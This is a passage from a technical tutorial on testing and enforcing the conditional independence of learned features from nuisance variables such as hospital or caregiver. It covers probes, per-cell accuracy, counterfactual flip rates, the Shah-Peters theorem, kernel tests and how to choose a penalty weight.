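A probe that can predict an attribute from the features doesn't show that the classifier uses that attribute. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) explains that probes also pick up features that merely correlate with the attribute. If hospital A treats more severe cases, a probe can identify the hospital from severity alone. The probe should also take as input whatever the penalty was applied to, such as the features or the output. In *Intersectional Invariant Learning for Fair Deepfake Detection* (2026), the method with the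 smallest error gaps between demographic groups had features from which the group was easier to predict than from another method's features, because its penalty applied only to the output.

### Accuracy in each cell

Measuring accuracy separately for every combination of label and hospital shows whether the leftover dependence affects predictions. These invented results are for two networks on the two-hospital task:

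| | Condition, A | Condition, B | No condition, A | No condition, B | Overall, training pattern | Overall, reversed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 95% | 70% | 70% | 95% | 92.5% | 72.5% |
| Penalty | 86% | 84% | 83% | 87% | 86.2% | 83.8% |

The last column can be calculated without new data. If the distribution of notes within each cell stays the same and only the referral pattern changes, overall accuracy is the average of the four cell accuracies, weighted by the new cell sizes. Parikh and colleagues prove that label-conditional matching still works after such a change and that marginal matching generally doesn't. In one test, they trained on groups with equal base rates and then evaluated on groups with increasingly unequal ones. The label-conditional method's error-rate gap stayed small, going from 0.05 to 0.03. For the marginal method, the difference in how often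 the two groups received a positive prediction grew from 0.02 to 0.19.

Small cells also make this check imprecise. With 50 notes in a cell and an accuracy of 80%, the 95% margin of error is about 11 percentage points. In the Communities & Crime data, label-conditional matching made the probe less accurate but didn't reduce the error-rate gap. Parikh and colleagues note that one cell in this dataset had fewer than 80 examples.

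To find out how well the network handles an unfamiliar style, the user has to train it without one hospital, test it on that hospital, and repeat this for each hospital in turn. Reweighting the cells can't measure this ability. Good results on two unseen hospitals count as only two successes, because the number of hospitals matters more here than the number of notes.

### Changing Z in individual inputs

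Even when the distributions match, a prediction can still flip when the caregiver changes. The direct check is to change Z in one input and compare the two predictions, which is the kind of stress test Veitch and colleagues set out to formalise.

*Counterfactual Marginalisation* (Ibrahim, Warr and colleagues, 2026) does this for chest X-rays. An image generator produces 16 versions of each patient's X-ray, one for each combination of two sexes and eight ages. The flip rate is the share of versions for which the diagnosis changes. Computing it requires no disease labels.

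One test of the method used deliberately biased classifiers, made for example by adding a constant to the score of every female patient. With a constant of 1, the ordinary test loss barely changed, from 0.444 to 0.443, but the average loss over the altered images rose from 0.594 to 0.771. Over nine such increases in bias, the loss on altered images rose in 8.7 of the nine cases on average across repetitions, and the ordinary loss rose in 6.3.

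The flip rate itself is harder to interpret. When Ibrahim and colleagues tested on a second database, the flip rate was 14.3% even for the classifier without added bias, and 17.4% for the one with the strongest age bias. Some of those flips may come from flaws in the generated images, and they caution that their metrics depend on the generator. Passing each image through the generator without changing age or sex would show how many flips the generator causes by itself. The same control works for notes that a language model rewrites.

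### The Shah-Peters theorem

The shuffling test works because many notes share a label. With a continuous label, such as an exact haemoglobin level, no two notes do, and Shah and Peters prove that switching to another test does not solve the problem in general. If a test reports dependence with probability at most α for every continuous distribution where φ(X) ⟂ Z | Y holds, it also reports dependence with probability at most α for every continuous distribution where the condition fails. With α = 0.05, such a test does no better than reporting dependence at random 5% of the time, without looking at the data. This holds for every sample size, even if all the variables are bounded.

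*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of why conditional independence is hard to test. Suppose the thirtieth decimal place of the label affects both the feature and the nuisance variable, which are otherwise unrelated. They are independent given the exact label, but look strongly dependent in any real sample. A test that keeps its false alarm rate low in every case can rarely report dependence here, so it will also rarely detect real dependence that looks the same.

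The label is the only variable that must be continuous for the theorem to apply. Shah and Peters point out that if the label is discrete, one can test within each value and combine the results, so the theorem is no obstacle for the two-hospital task. It may not be an obstacle for haemoglobin either, if the laboratory rounds to one decimal place. If 20,000 notes share about 100 rounded values, each value has about 200 notes on average, and the user can shuffle Z among notes with the same value.

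Despite the theorem, a penalty for a continuous label can push the features in a useful direction, because doing so doesn't require a guarantee about false alarms. But the theorem rules out certifying the result without assumptions. A high or low value of CIRCE on held-out notes is informative only if the relation between Z and the label is smooth enough for a regression to learn.

### False alarms from regression error

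Conditional independence tests with continuous labels often find dependence where there is none. For the kernel-based conditional independence test (KCI), He and colleagues traced these false alarms to regression errors. KCI resembles CIRCE but subtracts a prediction based on Y from the features as well as from Z. If the two regressions make errors at the same values of Y, the residuals share a pattern and look dependent.

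Suppose both regressions are off by 0.1 standard deviations, always in the same direction. The product of the residuals then averages 0.01 instead of zero. With unit-variance residuals, the standard error of that average is about 1/√n, which is 0.05 for 400 notes, so nobody would notice the bias. With 40,000 notes it is 0.005, and the false dependence is two standard errors from zero. More test data therefore makes a false alarm more likely unless the regressions also improve. For this reason, Shah and Peters require the product of the two mean squared errors to shrink faster than 1/n for the GCM.

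He and colleagues also prove that if the true averages given Y were known, a test with a guaranteed false-alarm rate could detect any dependence with enough data. The only difficulty is therefore estimating those averages.

In one simulation, the correlation between the residuals was positive at some values of Y and negative at others, and it averaged zero. The GCM can't detect this, but a kernel on the label can if it has the right width. However, the width that gives the strongest signal may also be the one that best picks up regression errors. False alarms rose sharply at some widths when the regressions had 200 training examples, but stayed under control at every width when they had 1,000.

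*Practical Kernel Tests of Conditional Independence* proposes three repairs:

- Fit the regression for the features twice, on separate halves of the data, and use one fit for each note in a pair. The random errors of the two fits are then unrelated, which helps more than the smaller samples hurt.
- Use extra data for the regression of Z on Y. A hospital may have many haemoglobin results and ages without a matching note.
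- Use a simpler kernel for the regression of the features, which needs less data.

In a simulation with 100 test examples and a target false-alarm rate of 5%, the repaired test's false-alarm rate approached the target fastest as the extra data grew. CIRCE reached the target only with 1,000 extra examples, and it then missed real dependence about 90% of the time. So a penalty that works well in training can be a poor test. He et al. warn that splitting the data doesn't solve the problem by itself.

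*Toward Scalable and Valid Conditional Independence Testing with Spectral Representations* (Fröhlich, Kostić and colleagues, 2026) replaces fixed kernels with learned ones. It trains networks to find the d pairs of functions that capture the most remaining dependence, then computes a test statistic from these "spectral features" on separate data. Under independence, the statistic approaches a chi-squared distribution with d² degrees of freedom, so the threshold is easy to look up. This guarantee holds for large samples and depends on how well the networks have learned the functions, so estimation error is still the main weakness.

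### When shuffling changes nothing

If every note has a different caregiver, shuffling the caregivers doesn't change the penalty. Every shuffle ties with the real value, so the p-value is 1 whatever the network has learned. If only one pair among 128 notes shares a caregiver, the test only compares that pair's similarity with that of the other 8,127 possible pairs.

The p-value is also 1 if each label occurs at only one hospital, because all the notes shuffled together then have the same hospital name. With two hospitals per label, a shortcut that only reveals the label still passes. A probe that receives the label fails in the same cases, and if a caregiver wrote only one note, the probe has no second note to test on. A p-value near 1 is therefore a reason to count how many shuffles could have changed the result.

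Some checks remain possible:

- Replace the caregiver with a coarser variable, such as the department, and run the shuffles on that.
- Compare predictions for same-day notes about one patient by different caregivers.
- Test on new people, as in the EEG study of Parkinson's disease.
- Collect a few counterexamples. If hospital A supplied only patients with the condition, 100 notes from A about patients without it would be enough to reveal a strong shortcut. A classifier that calls 60 of them positive, when its false-alarm rate elsewhere is 15%, is probably recognising the hospital.

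### Choosing λ without data from the new hospital

Selecting λ by ordinary validation accuracy tends to give λ = 0, because the shortcut works on validation notes from the same hospitals. In the invented results above, this would mean choosing the network without a penalty, which has 92.5% accuracy, compared with 86.2% for the network with one.

When every cell has enough examples, the user can instead calculate the worst accuracy over all referral patterns that keep the label frequencies fixed. This is the accuracy at the worst hospital for each label, averaged over the labels. It is 70% without the penalty and 83.5% with it. With three or more hospitals, the user can also leave out one at a time and choose the λ that performs best on average on the omitted hospital. This doesn't work with only two hospitals, because leaving one out removes all variation in Z and the penalty then has no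 distributions to compare.

*Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026) selects a model with a rule that would also work for choosing λ. Its language model summarises text, and the model's internal features reveal the patient's recorded race. The rule limits how well a logistic regression may predict race from these features on balanced validation data. Among the saved versions of the model that meet the limit, it selects the one with the best summaries. The paper uses a non-linear probe only for the final evaluation, so the selection doesn't bias the probe's result. For label-conditional matching, the limit should apply to a probe within each label.

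Such a rule must include the task score, because a network that gives every note the same features passes every test of independence. Trying several values of λ also helps, since a larger λ doesn't always remove more of the dependence. In Elazar and Goldberg's experiment, the fresh classifier recovered race with 56.0% accuracy at λ = 1 and 60.2% at λ = 3, and at λ = 5 the network no longer learned to predict sentiment. If every caregiver is a singleton, none of these rules can be used to choose λ for the caregiver penalty.

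### Symptoms and likely causes

| Symptom | Likely causes | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| The penalty is zero from the first step | Each label occurs in only one group, or an unbiased estimate has only singletons to work with | Count the notes per cell and the same-cell pairs per batch |
| All features of a class are identical | A biased estimate on tiny cells, or an adversary that has memorised the notes | Merge nuisance values, or use pairs of notes about the same patient |
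| The network predicts one class for every input | λ is too large, or marginal matching has erased the label | Lower λ, and check whether to condition on the label |
| The training penalty is low but the held-out penalty is high | The network has memorised the training notes, or has too many features for the size of the cells | Penalise fewer features, stop training earlier or train in two stages |
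| The penalty falls but a fresh probe does as well as before | The features have shrunk, or the penalty compares only means | Standardise the features and try a Gaussian kernel |
| The adversary is at chance but a fresh probe succeeds | The adversary is too weak or can't keep up with the encoder | Use several adversaries or a kernel penalty, and repeat the probe on new people |
| The held-out penalty is low but accuracy drops at a new hospital | A shortcut that reveals only the label, a label seen at only one hospital, or an unfamiliar style | Draw the graph of labels and hospitals, and collect the missing combinations |
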